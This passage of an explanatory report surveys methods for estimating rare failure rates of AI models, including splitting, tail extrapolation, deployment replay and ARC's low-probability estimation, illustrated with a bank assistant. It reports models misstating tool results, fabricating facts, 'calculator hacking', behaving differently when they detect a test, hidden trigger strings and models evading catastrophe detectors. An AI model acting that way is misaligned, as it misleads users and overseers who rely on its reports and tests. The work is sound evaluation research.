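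The bank draws 200 messages from the reference distribution, D, and keeps the 20 whose replies score highest. The lowest of these 20 scores becomes the cut-off. The bank then builds a new set of 200 by repeatedly making small random changes to the 20 messages. It rejects any change that takes the score below the cut-off, and accepts the others with a probability that depends on how common the old and new messages are under D. After enough changes, the new messages are distributed like messages from D whose replies score at or above the cut-off. The bank keeps the top 20 of the new set and repeats the process until many of the replies are failures.

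| Round | Cut-off score | Messages at or above it | Running estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 20 of 200 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 35 | 20 of 200 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 60 | 20 of 200 | 0.001 |
| 4 | 80 | 20 of 200 | 0.0001 |
| 5 | 100 (failure) | 60 of 200 | 0.00003 |

The failure probability is the product of the shares, 0.1^4 × 0.3 = 3 × 10^−5. The test uses about 1,000 messages, while 1,000 ordinary random messages would contain 0.03 failures on average.

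If the messages in each round were independent, the squared relative errors of the five shares would add up. For a share q measured on N messages, the squared relative error is (1 − q)/(qN), so the total is 4 × 0.045 + 0.012, and its square root is about 44%. Reducing the error to 30% would take about 430 messages a round, or roughly 2,100 in all. Direct sampling would need about 370,000 for the same error.

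The real gain is smaller because the messages in later rounds are not independent. Each comes from a chain of small changes to one of 20 survivors, so many are near-copies. If 200 such messages are only as informative as 50 independent ones, the relative error rises from 44% to about 79%. Making many changes before recording each message reduces the correlation, but every change requires another run of the network.

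The idea goes back to work by Kahn and Harris in 1951 on particles passing through a barrier. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) applied it to neural networks in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*. They measured the probability of failure over random inputs, with every input in a stated range equally likely. One of their networks predicted from six numbers whether two cars would collide. Formal verification had already established that 172 of 500 properties of this network could be violated. Webb and colleagues' method found violations of all 172 and estimated a violation probability of zero for the other 328. Direct sampling with 10 billion inputs per property missed the eight rarest violations.

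A typical run took about three seconds, while direct sampling took three minutes. But Webb and colleagues kept 10,000 samples in each round and changed each one 1,000 times to reduce the correlation between samples, so each round took about 10 million evaluations. That is practical for a network with a few dozen neurons but impractical for a large language model. On an image classifier with about 2 million parameters, they cut the number of samples to 300, and the results still agreed with direct sampling wherever failures were common enough to check.

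Splitting also showed how failure rates changed during training, which a yes-or-no verifier can't do. Webb and colleagues tracked a network while it was being trained to resist changes of up to 0.1 in each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Violations also became rarer for changes of up to 0.2, but for changes of up to 0.3, the network began to lose robustness after about 20 rounds of training.

### Splitting applied to language models

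Eshra and colleagues' method, RareTrap, applies splitting to language models. They needed prompts that could be changed slightly, so they constructed a distribution of them. Their program draws 200 numbers from a normal distribution and turns them into 40 points in the space that a small surrogate model uses to represent tokens. The token nearest to each point becomes part of the prompt. A small change to the numbers makes a small change to the prompt, but the resulting string of tokens is not a question that a customer would ask.

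The experiments measured two failures that waste computing power: replies of at least 20,000 tokens, and replies that consist almost entirely of repetition. Both have a natural severity score. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the longest tenth of 1,000 replies had at least 878 tokens. The next two cut-offs, each again keeping the longest tenth, were 1,719 and 8,118 tokens. About a third of the replies above the last cut-off reached 20,000 tokens. Multiplying these fractions gives an estimated probability of 0.1^3 × 0.335, or 3.35 × 10^−4, for a reply of at least 20,000 tokens. This estimate took 3,700 queries, whereas direct sampling would need about 33,000 for a relative error of 30%.

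GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting had an estimated rate of 1.3%, but the gap doesn't show that it is worse than Claude. The two models ran at different settings, and a safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts sent to Claude. Both also used their providers' default settings, which include random sampling, so their rates reflect randomness in both the prompts and the answers. The ten open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, ran at temperature zero, so only the prompts varied. With the same surrogate, their rates of overlong replies ranged from 0.13% to 100%.

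Eshra and colleagues' probability estimates from as few as 200 evaluations didn't use splitting. In 16 of 40 tests on open-weight models, at least 20 of the first 200 prompts caused a failure, so the researchers reported that share. The tests that needed splitting took between 1,900 and 3,700 evaluations. In four of the tests, they ran RareTrap five times and compared the average with direct sampling, and each average fell within the 95% interval. They make no claim about accuracy for much rarer failures, and they warn that ties in severity between replies can bias the result.

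The choice of surrogate can matter as much as the choice of model. Nemotron Nano 9B produced overlong replies to 54.5% of prompts when it served as its own surrogate, and to 0.93% when Qwen3-0.6B was the surrogate. For this reason, Eshra and colleagues call their figures "controlled reference measures" and say the figures don't estimate how often overlong replies occur in use. The figures can be used to compare two models on the same artificial prompts, but the bank couldn't use them to predict how often its customers will receive a 20,000-token reply.

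### Failures with no warning signs

Splitting works best when severity rises steadily towards failure. *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation* (2015) reports 100 runs on such a problem, with a linear score and a known answer. The method was fairly accurate and far more efficient than direct sampling. *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation* (2017) points out that the method resembles an optimisation procedure, since it moves step by step from ordinary inputs towards failure. Like other such procedures, it can go in the wrong direction, and the paper constructs examples where it does.

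*Niching Subset Simulation* (2022) demonstrates the problem on a function of only two inputs. The search can find some failures but miss the part of the failure region that holds most of the probability, and so severely underestimate the failure probability. Over 100 runs, the estimates formed two clusters instead of spreading around the true value. A tester who ran the method once and got an estimate in the wrong cluster would see a normal run that found plenty of failures.

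This could happen to the bank too. Suppose the secret string that triggers a disclosure is again the word "unauthorised", and one customer message in 1,000 contains it. The replies to other messages show no sign of this. The assistant also has the gradual failure from the table, with a probability of 3 × 10^−5. There is an 82% chance that none of the first 200 messages contains the word. If none does, the chains don't reach such messages in later rounds either, because small changes to a question about a joint account will almost never introduce "unauthorised". Those rounds should include more and more messages with the word, since they all score 100. The bank then reports a rate of about 3 × 10^−5, when the true rate is 34 times higher.

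In the other 18% of runs, the word appears in the first round and the estimate is 0.5% or more, which is far too high. As with the badly chosen weights, the average over many runs is about right, but a single run is likely to be badly wrong. Repeating the test from fresh random messages would help here, because some runs would give different estimates from the rest. It wouldn't help with a random string of 12 letters, which no run would ever find.

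Without trusting its severity score, the bank can make only a much weaker claim. The first 200 messages are independent draws from the reference distribution, so if none of them fails, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.5% on the failure rate. The lower figure of 3 × 10^−5 depends on the assumption that the search can reach every important kind of failure. Dorman and colleagues note that when a property is zero for nearly all outputs, someone has to design a substitute score for their method that varies smoothly and tracks the real failure.

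Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) warn in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* that methods using only a system's outputs can dangerously underestimate the failure probability without any diagnostic revealing the error. They propose training a neural network on samples from such a method to learn where failures occur, then using the network for importance sampling. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020), an earlier account of this approach, claims that the resulting bound on the failure probability becomes looser but stays correct if the trained network is poor. No such guarantee can cover every possible system, because two assistants that differ only in a secret trigger can pass the same tests. A tight bound therefore requires an assumption about where failures can lie.

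Webb and colleagues state a similar limit for their method. It stops and reports zero once the running estimate falls below a chosen minimum, so it can miss failures that occupy a tiny part of the input space. They recommend the method for inputs that arise by chance, and say it may not be suitable when there is an effective adversary, because the distance to the nearest failure may then matter more than how common failures are.

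Red teaming, like splitting, moves towards inputs that cause worse behaviour. But red teamers don't record what fraction of the reference distribution they discard at each step, so their results don't give a failure rate for ordinary customers. They can, however, find failures that no severity score leads to, because a person can guess that a particular word matters, read about an attack on another bank or talk to a former employee.

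Once the red team has found a kind of failure, the bank can measure how often it occurs. If testers discover the problem with "unauthorised", the bank can check what share of last month's messages contain the word and make those messages half of its next test. If the true share is one in 1,000, each failure among them would have a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002.

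## Can failures in use be forecast from tests before release?

Importance sampling and splitting produce failures during a test and then estimate how rare they are. Jones and colleagues instead predict failures that their tests never produced, by measuring how close each query came to causing one. Researchers at OpenAI rerun old conversations through a new model before its release. Both kinds of forecast can be checked against later data.

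### Extrapolating from near misses

Suppose the bank draws 1,000 messages from its reference distribution, sends each one once, and the assistant never discloses a balance. By the rule of three, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%. But this calculation doesn't show how the messages differ. One might have an elicitation probability of one in 10,000 and another a probability of one in a billion, and the bank can't distinguish them from a single acceptable reply to each.

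Jones and colleagues use these differences in four steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of every test query, either by calculating it from the token probabilities, if only one particular text counts as a failure, or by sampling many answers.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. A probability of one in a million has a score of −2.63, one in 10,000 has −2.22, and one half has 0.37.
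3. Fit a straight line, ln S(ψ) = aψ + b, to the ten highest scores. Here S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, which is about 1/1,000 at the highest of 1,000 scores and about 2/1,000 at the next.
4. Set S(ψ) to 1/n and solve for ψ, which gives ψ = −(ln n + b)/a. (The paper prints this with the wrong sign in front of b.) Converting ψ back into a probability gives the highest elicitation probability to expect among n queries.

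The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in big samples. For many kinds of data, these values approximately follow a Gumbel distribution, whose upper tail is nearly straight on this scale.

On such a line, every tenfold increase in n multiplies ln p by the same factor. Suppose that one of the bank's test messages in 100 has an elicitation probability above one in a million, and that the highest of all 1,000 is one in 10,000. Between these two points, ln p shrinks by a third, from −13.8 to −9.2. If it keeps shrinking by a third each time, the forecast is:

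| Number of messages | Highest elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.000001 | Test |
| 1,000 | 0.0001 | Test |
| 10,000 | 0.002 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 0.017 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 0.065 | Forecast |

The bank expects a million messages a month, so it should expect one of them to have about a 6.5% chance of causing a disclosure. The chance of at least one disclosure during the month is roughly 70%, because thousands of other messages each add a small chance. Jones and colleagues also found in experiments that the risk across all queries could be high even though no single query was likely to cause a failure.

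### How accurate the extrapolation was

The main experiments used requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 requests for each substance. Jones and colleagues used 100, 500 or 1,000 of these requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, so the longest forecasts covered 900 times as many requests as they were based on. In most of these tests, failure meant producing one fixed harmful sentence.

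When forecasts for 90,000 requests were based on 900, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all combinations of sizes and models, 72% were that close. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of only the highest, was too low 72% of the time.

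A smaller experiment was closer to how people judge real failures. It counted any sampled answer from Claude 3.5 Haiku as a failure if it contained a specific keyword, such as "bleach" for chlorine gas. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted when the highest elicitation probability would exceed one half. Another experiment, with no attackers, varied the standing instructions for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and forecast the highest probability that it would choose a misaligned answer, such as a power-seeking one, to a multiple-choice question. The average error was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the bell curve.

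These results support the method only when the test queries and the later queries come from the same distribution and differ only in number, as Jones and colleagues assume. A fraudster who adjusts each message in response to the last reply breaks this assumption, and so do customers who start using the assistant for something new. The forecast also has no confidence level. The rule of three gives a bound that holds for any failure rate, but the extrapolation is accurate only if the straight line continues to hold beyond the test data. Because the line depends on ten scores, another sample of 1,000 messages could give quite a different forecast.

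### Rare kinds of input

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, analyse how these forecasts go wrong. They divide the error into three main parts, plus a remainder that is small for some shapes of tail and large for others:

forecast score − highest actual score ≈ rank term + curvature term − occupancy term

The rank term is noise that arises because the highest of 1,000 scores is a one-in-1,000 score only on average. In a particular sample, it may be rarer or more common. With ten points and the usual way of assigning their ranks, this noise makes the forecast too high on average. The curvature term appears when the true tail bends away from a straight line, and it can make the forecast too high or too low.

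The occupancy term is the most dangerous, because it always makes the forecast too low. Suppose one customer in 20,000 pastes in a whole bank statement, and such messages are far more likely than others to cause a disclosure. A test of 1,000 messages has a 95% chance of containing none of them, while a month's million messages will contain about 50. The bank's line would then describe only ordinary messages, even if it fit them perfectly. A better curve wouldn't help, because the scores of ordinary messages may carry no information about pasted statements.

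Schwarzer and Niekum tested the method on real queries from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. For 85,601 English prompts labelled toxic in the collection, they measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. They did this for eleven open-weight models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 270 million to 32 billion parameters. For every model, the typical forecast was too low at some of the deployment sizes tested. At the deployment size where each model's forecast was worst, the true highest probability was between 5 and 246 times the forecast. Forecasts were not consistently better or worse for larger models.

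Those forecasts used only 44 prompts each, fewer than Jones and colleagues ever used. Reporting each model's worst size also makes the errors look larger than they typically were. The measurements don't show how much of the error came from missing kinds of prompt and how much from curvature. In larger tests on WildChat, which used 5,000 prompts to forecast results for 50,000, the average forecast was too high for four of five scores, including reply length and a similar offensive-word score. Schwarzer and Niekum suspect that some of these scores level off near a ceiling while the fitted line keeps rising. The bank therefore can't correct its forecast by adding a fixed margin.

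### Training a model to be predictable

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. They repeatedly split a large set of queries at random into a small test set and a larger set that stands in for later use. They fit the line to the test set, measure how far its forecast is from the highest scores in the larger set, and adjust the model's weights to reduce that error.

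Used on its own, this procedure can make a model more dangerous. If a forecast is too low, training can correct the forecast by raising the test scores until the line reaches the worst case. This happened in a password game where a small model was told never to reveal a secret word. Training reduced the squared forecast error from 2.9 to 0.33, but it also raised the highest probability of a leak on new prompts from about 0.11 to over 0.5.

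To prevent this, Schwarzer and Niekum added a rule that blocks any part of the training signal that would raise a query's risk score. With this rule and longer training on fresh random splits, the typical forecast error fell from about 1.8 orders of magnitude to 0.3, and the highest leak probability fell by about 40 orders of magnitude. Ordinary safety training reduced the highest leak probability by a similar amount but improved the forecast much less. The lower risk under Schwarzer and Niekum's method comes from the added rule, and a more accurate forecast is not evidence that a model is safer.

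Sampling cannot confirm a fall of 40 orders of magnitude, but Schwarzer and Niekum used it to check whether larger models, trained on a harder version of the game, still revealed the password later in their replies. The original model revealed it in 388 of 8,064 sampled replies, and the trained models revealed it in none.

Part of the improvement in the forecasts occurs because training can squeeze the highest scores closer together, which shrinks the error of any line fitted through them. In a later set of runs with the same rule, the forecasts were worse after training than before when measured in a way that discounts this effect. A gentler version of the training, which keeps the scores near their original values, reduced the squared error by a factor of 4.4, or 3.5 with the squeezing discounted. The highest leak probability fell by a factor of about 400.

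Forecast and risk scores can improve even when a model stops giving usable answers. In the first training runs on toxic WildChat prompts, the forecasts improved at all four model sizes and the measured risk fell by 47 to 83 orders of magnitude. But the trained models had learned to begin almost every reply with asterisks, and when the researchers gave some of them 16 ordinary prompts, none produced a usable answer. The measured risk still fell because a model that can't answer will rarely begin a reply with an offensive word. Schwarzer and Niekum don't count these runs as evidence for their method, and they recommend checking trained models with measurements not used in training.

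The training also needs risk scores for a very large set of queries, which extrapolation was meant to make unnecessary. The training is worthwhile mainly when a developer will make many later forecasts from small tests. Schwarzer and Niekum tested the method only on the kinds of query used in training, so their results don't show that it would help the bank with a kind of message nobody had thought of.

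### Replaying past conversations

Extrapolation can start from any sample of queries, including artificial ones. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) starts from real conversations. It uses the same basic method as OpenAI's simulation of internal coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra, but also compares its forecasts with what happened after release.

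The researchers pick random user messages from recent conversations with an existing model. They cut each conversation off after the chosen message and have the new model write the next reply. An automated audit searches these replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, and model-based graders count the known kinds. The share of replies that the graders flag is the forecast. After release, the same graders count misbehaviour in real conversations with the new model.

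The bank could do this by taking last month's conversations with its current assistant and having the new assistant write the next message in each. The reference distribution would then come from actual customers' conversations, so the bank would not have to guess what customers might type.

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, from hateful content to false claims of having finished a task. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

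| Misbehaviour | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for tool results correctly predicted that the rate would triple. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. The real rate was 21 times the forecast. Using GPT-5.2's rate as the forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been off by a factor of only about three.

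### Comparing the forecasts with simpler ones

Across 60 pairs of category and release, the forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But any sensible forecast will correlate strongly with the real rates, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. For the 20 GPT-5.4 categories, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that just repeats GPT-5.2's rates.

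Comparisons with simpler forecasts are therefore more informative. Williams and colleagues registered two of them in advance. One simple forecast repeats the previous model's real rate. The other uses OpenAI's "challenging prompts", which are real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, and converts a model's score on them into an expected rate in use. The researchers revised their simulation after GPT-5.4's release but before looking at the real rates, and they corrected errors in the comparison data after looking. Williams and colleagues report the p-value at each stage, which is the chance of seeing an advantage at least this large if the simulation were really no better:

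| Stage | Against challenging prompts | Against the previous rate |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts from before release | 0.135 | 0.642 |
| Revised forecasts, real rates still unseen | 0.006 | 0.199 |
| After corrections, real rates seen | 0.047 | 0.657 |

The final comparison with the challenging-prompts forecast gives a p-value just below the usual threshold of 0.05, but Williams and colleagues say it should not be called confirmatory, because they made the last corrections after seeing the outcomes. The corrections did strengthen the challenging-prompts forecast, so they worked against the researchers' own method. There was no good evidence at any stage that the simulation beat the previous rate overall.

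The simulation did better where behaviour changed. For GPT-5.4, its forecast was closer to the real rate than the previous rate was in 8 of the 11 categories whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. Over three releases, it also predicted the direction of large changes correctly in 12 of the 13 cases where a comparison was possible, while forecasts from challenging prompts were right in 7. A developer doesn't know before release which rates will change, so this advantage is hard to use for any single category. The simulation is still useful as a warning, because it can predict that a new model will be worse, and a forecast that repeats the old rate never can.

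### Two sources of error

A forecast can be wrong because customers send different messages to the new model, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the conditions of real use. To measure these effects separately, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 write new replies to prefixes from its own real conversations. Any difference between those replies and its real ones had to come from the simulated environment. The difference between those replies and the ones it wrote to prefixes from GPT-5.2's conversations showed the effect of using old prefixes.

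The largest errors came mainly from the environment. Without that source of error, the worst forecast for any category would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect that the simulation generated replies through a different software pipeline from the real service, and they have since fixed this. This is encouraging because engineers can improve a simulation but can't know what future customers will type. However, the result comes from one change of model, and GPT-5.4 was a modest step from GPT-5.2.

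A single model's misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week than they changed between releases, although updates to the model's instructions may explain some of this. Williams and colleagues had sampled conversations from long periods and concluded that the most recent ones might have been a better choice. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) supports that conclusion. It finds that, as users' text changes over time, recent evaluations predict later performance better than scores pooled over a long period.

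Tools make the environment harder to reproduce. If the bank's new assistant looks up an account that the old one never opened, the old conversation contains no result to give it. Connecting an untested assistant to live records could cause the disclosure that the bank wants to predict. For coding tasks, Williams and colleagues used another language model to simulate the tools, with access to the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, past tool results and read-only versions of network services. A GPT-5.4 judge mistook the simulated run for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulating model lacked that access, the rate was 11.6%.

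Outsiders don't have OpenAI's private conversations, but they can use public ones. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations with each of three models. The forecasts missed the real rates by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. This is surprisingly good, since the WildChat conversations are from 2023 and 2024 and were with much older models. But the WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more only 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

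### Whether the model can recognise the test

Another advantage of replayed conversations over artificial tests is that they look real. Williams and colleagues showed transcripts of GPT-5.2 to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The copy classified 5.1% of replayed conversations and 5.4% of real ones as tests, compared with 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from traditional evaluations, depending on the evaluation. Exam-style questions and requests for a file with a particular name seemed to make the traditional tests recognisable.

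These figures show whether a model can recognise a test when asked, but it may not do so unprompted. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned being in an alignment test in 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of replayed ones, but in between 1.2% and 26.8% of cases in two groups of traditional alignment tests. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, a forecast from traditional tests would be too optimistic. Replaying real conversations reduces that risk.

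### What replay leaves out

The forecasts apply only to the conversations that OpenAI could sample. Williams and colleagues left out temporary chats, conversations with attached files, enterprise customers, users who had not agreed to the use of their data, and traffic through the API, which other companies use to build their own products. A bank that built its assistant on the API would therefore have to replay its own customers' conversations to get a forecast.

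Each replay covers a single reply, so it misses the later effects of a mistake such as looking up the wrong record. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in early experiments and saw no meaningful improvement, but this result may not hold for agents on long tasks.

The same graders score the replayed and the real replies, so the comparison with real use tests whether the simulation predicts the graders' verdicts. If the graders always miss some kind of failure, its forecast rate and its measured rate after release will both be zero, and the forecast will seem perfect. For some categories, such as fabricated facts, a grader must also look in the model's reasoning for signs that it treated a claim as unsupported. Future models may reason less openly, which would make those signs harder to find.

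The audit for unfamiliar misbehaviour would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared. Williams and colleagues know of no other significant new kind of misbehaviour in the ChatGPT conversations they studied, so the audit's record consists of this one case. Because calculator hacking was fairly common, the case is limited evidence that the audit would find a rare behaviour.

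The main weakness of replay is that it can miss rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Replay could be combined with extrapolation, since a tester can measure elicitation probabilities for queries taken from old conversations. Jones and colleagues suggest building test sets from past use for this reason. The combination would still miss kinds of message that the old conversations don't contain, and users are likely to send such messages when a model gains new abilities. If the bank's new assistant can make payments and the old one could only answer questions, last month's conversations will contain few attempts to trick an assistant into sending money.

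## Can a network's internals reveal failures that no test has shown?

If a secret string of 12 random letters makes the bank's assistant disclose a balance, random testing will almost certainly miss the failure. But the assistant can react to the string only because its weights let it detect that string. Suppose that 12 internal units each switch on when the letter at one position matches the secret, and that the assistant discloses a balance when all 12 are on. In a test of 10,000 random strings, each unit would switch on about 385 times, but all 12 would almost certainly never switch on together. Someone who could see this structure could still calculate the failure probability as (1/26)^12, or about 10^−17, without testing any input that fails.

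The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes a general version of this calculation. Its example is an AI engineering assistant, M, that receives a project description x and suggests an action M(x). A catastrophe detector, C, outputs 1 if the action would cause large-scale harm and 0 otherwise. The task is to estimate the probability that C(M(x)) = 1 under a formally specified distribution of project descriptions, even when catastrophes are so rare that billions of random tests might not include one. ARC calls this low probability estimation. The result is a best guess based on the network's structure, without the guarantee of a verifier's proved range.

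### A red team that finds nothing

In adversarial training, a red team searches for inputs that cause a catastrophe, and developers train the model until those inputs no longer do. If the search finds nothing, the developers have nothing to train on and can't tell whether the model is safe or the search was too short.

ARC treats the red team as a random process. An AI system that writes attacks makes many choices that could have gone differently, such as the victim, the pretext and the wording. These choices define a distribution over inputs, and each attempt has some probability p of success, even if none has succeeded yet.

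Suppose the red team makes 10,000 attempts on each of two versions of the bank's assistant, and p is one in a million for the riskier version and one in a trillion for the safer one. All 10,000 attempts will almost certainly fail on the safer version, and there is a 99% chance that they all fail on the riskier one too. But if fraudsters later make 100 million attempts of the same kind, they can expect about 100 successes against the riskier version and will almost certainly have none against the safer one. With a good estimate of p for each version, the bank would know which to launch. The estimates would apply only to fraudsters who work as the red team did, and ARC acknowledges that users may search harder or try inputs that the red team never considered.

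### What the detector has to catch

ARC reserves "catastrophic" for behaviour that must never happen even once. No formula can define such behaviour for an engineering assistant, so ARC would use a weaker AI system that people trust to identify it. This system could spend longer on each action than M did, question M about the action's parts, run experiments and flag anything it can't understand. ARC assumes that these checks would be too expensive to run on every action in use. If they weren't, developers could run them all and block the flagged actions.

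If a detector recognises only a small share of catastrophes, the estimate will be too low, but it may still be high enough to distinguish a model that sometimes tries to cause a catastrophe from one that never does. But if M can identify catastrophic actions that the detector never recognises, the estimate could be zero even if M is very dangerous.

False alarms can outnumber rare failures with this method, as they can in random testing. But people can't remove the false alarms by checking flagged outputs, because the method produces only a probability.

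ARC hopes to improve imperfect detectors by distinguishing actions that look harmless because they are harmless from actions that the model M chose because they look harmless. It hasn't made this a priority, because it thinks it is more likely to fail at finding estimation methods than at finding a useful definition of catastrophe.

### Passing a distribution through the layers

A network computes its output in layers, and the numbers that each layer passes to the next are called activations. If the detector is also a network, M and C together form one larger network that ends in a 0 or a 1. ARC's simplest method follows a whole distribution of inputs through this network:

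1. Describe the inputs by a multivariate Gaussian, a bell curve in many dimensions. This requires the average of each number and the covariance of each pair, which measures how far the two rise and fall together.
2. Calculate the averages and covariances of the activations after the next layer.
3. Replace the true distribution of those activations, which usually isn't a bell curve, with the Gaussian that has the same averages and covariances.
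4. Repeat until the last layer, and read off the probability of a 1.

The method never runs the network on an individual input. Step 3 uses the Gaussian closest to the true distribution, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between distributions. This Gaussian can still be badly wrong about rare events.

For example, suppose x follows a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Then relu(x) has a mean of about 0.40 and a standard deviation of about 0.58. Under a Gaussian with that mean and standard deviation, the probability of a value above 3 is about 4 in a million. The true probability that relu(x) exceeds 3 is about 1,350 in a million, roughly 320 times higher. The Gaussian approximation also puts about a quarter of its probability on negative numbers, which a relu never outputs.

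Another of ARC's methods describes activations as a sum of features, which are patterns that switch on independently and with varying strength. Suppose the detector flags an action only if it is extreme in 20 ways at once, and the feature behind each of these is active for one input in 100. The estimated probability of a flagged action is then (1/100)^20, or 10^−40. But the right features may be hard to learn, because a feature for lethality might be crucial for predicting catastrophes and nearly useless for describing typical activations. A method that fits typical activations may therefore never learn it. ARC calls how to choose a better measure of fit a major open question.

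### When two layers compute the same thing

ARC considers layer-by-layer modelling fundamentally flawed, and gives a counterexample. Let h be a complicated function that outputs 1 for half of all inputs and 0 for the rest, in a pattern that looks random. The network has two layers:

- Layer 1 receives x and passes on both x and y = h(x).
- Layer 2 calculates h(x) again and outputs 1 if the result equals y.

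Since h(x) always equals itself, the network outputs 1 for every input. But h is too complicated for the model of the activations to capture how y depends on x, so the model treats y as a coin flip independent of x. At layer 2, it treats h(x) as another independent coin flip. Two such flips match half the time, so the method estimates a 0.5 probability that the network outputs 1.

The interval calculation for the two-neuron network involved a similar mistake, but its interval was still correct, whereas the estimate of 0.5 is wrong. If layer 2 returned 1 only when the two values differed, the estimate would again be 0.5, but the true probability would be zero. A few dozen random tests would reveal either error, but not a similar error in an estimate of one in a billion.

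An estimator can fix this by recognising that both layers calculate h(x) and treating its value as one coin flip. But it then has to model all the layers together, which creates another problem. Suppose a function has an even chance of never outputting 1 and an even chance of outputting 1 for exactly one of its N possible inputs, and it isn't feasible to work out which is the case. A sensible estimate of the probability of a 1 is 1/(2N). If the estimator may use only combinations of activations that some real input produces, it can't give this answer without finding the failing input. If it may also use impossible combinations, it will go wrong on networks that check their own activations for consistency, because it will predict that some checks fail when they all pass. ARC suggests basing estimates on summary figures, such as averages and covariances, without requiring that any actual distribution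 has those figures.

### An experiment on small language models

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested several methods on a problem small enough to check the answers. The models were transformers with one, two and four layers, and the rare event was one particular token being the model's most probable next token. The inputs came from eight distributions, including hexadecimal characters, fragments of Python code and jumbled English words, with each token drawn independently of the others.

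For each distribution, Wu and Hilton chose 256 target tokens with true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They established these probabilities by running about 4.3 billion random inputs. Each method could then use only as much computation as about 65,000 runs, so ordinary random testing would nearly always have estimated the probability as zero.

| Method | Approach |
|---|---|
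| Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) | Makes each input token more common if, on its own, it tends to raise the target's score |
| Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) | Changes one token at a time, moving towards whole inputs that give the target a high score |
| Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) | Splits activations into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs |
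| Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD) | Fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score |

Both importance sampling methods look for inputs that produce the target. The other two methods are forms of what Wu and Hilton call activation extrapolation, which needs no such input. Suppose each tested input gives two numbers, a and b, and the network produces the target when a + b is at least 8. If the largest a is 4 and the largest b is 5, but they come from different inputs, it's possible that no test reached 8. QLD pairs every a with every b and calculates the share of pairs that reach 8. 65,000 inputs give over 4 billion pairs, but QLD uses sorting to avoid checking each one. The share is a good estimate of the target's probability only if a and b are roughly independent.

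The error measure was the Itakura–Saito loss. If r is the true probability divided by the estimate, then:

loss = r − ln r − 1

The loss is zero for a perfect estimate, 1.4 for an estimate ten times too high, and 6.7 for one ten times too low. It is infinite for an estimate of zero, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a fitted curve before calculating the loss.

The two importance sampling methods, ITGIS and MHIS, performed best. ITGIS did better on the smaller models and MHIS on the larger ones, probably because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens. QLD came next, and GLD was barely better than giving the same answer for every token. The scores also varied considerably between distributions.

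This result is evidence against the idea that internals give better estimates than a search for failing inputs. In a talk about the work, *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) conceded that black-box methods were performing better, but said the line between them and methods that use internals was somewhat arbitrary. The importance sampling methods used gradients, which depend on the weights, while QLD used only the last hidden layer.

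A search sometimes has no chance of succeeding. SHA-256 is a standard hash function that turns any text into 256 seemingly random bits. If a model output the SHA-256 hash of its input, nobody could feasibly find an input that produced one chosen output, so importance sampling would estimate that output's probability as zero. Treating the bits as coin flips gives 2^−256, or about 10^−77. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which estimates the probability of rare answers to one fixed input, notes that earlier sampling methods for that problem have a similar weakness because they need examples of the rare event to learn from.

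### How the error measure changes the ranking

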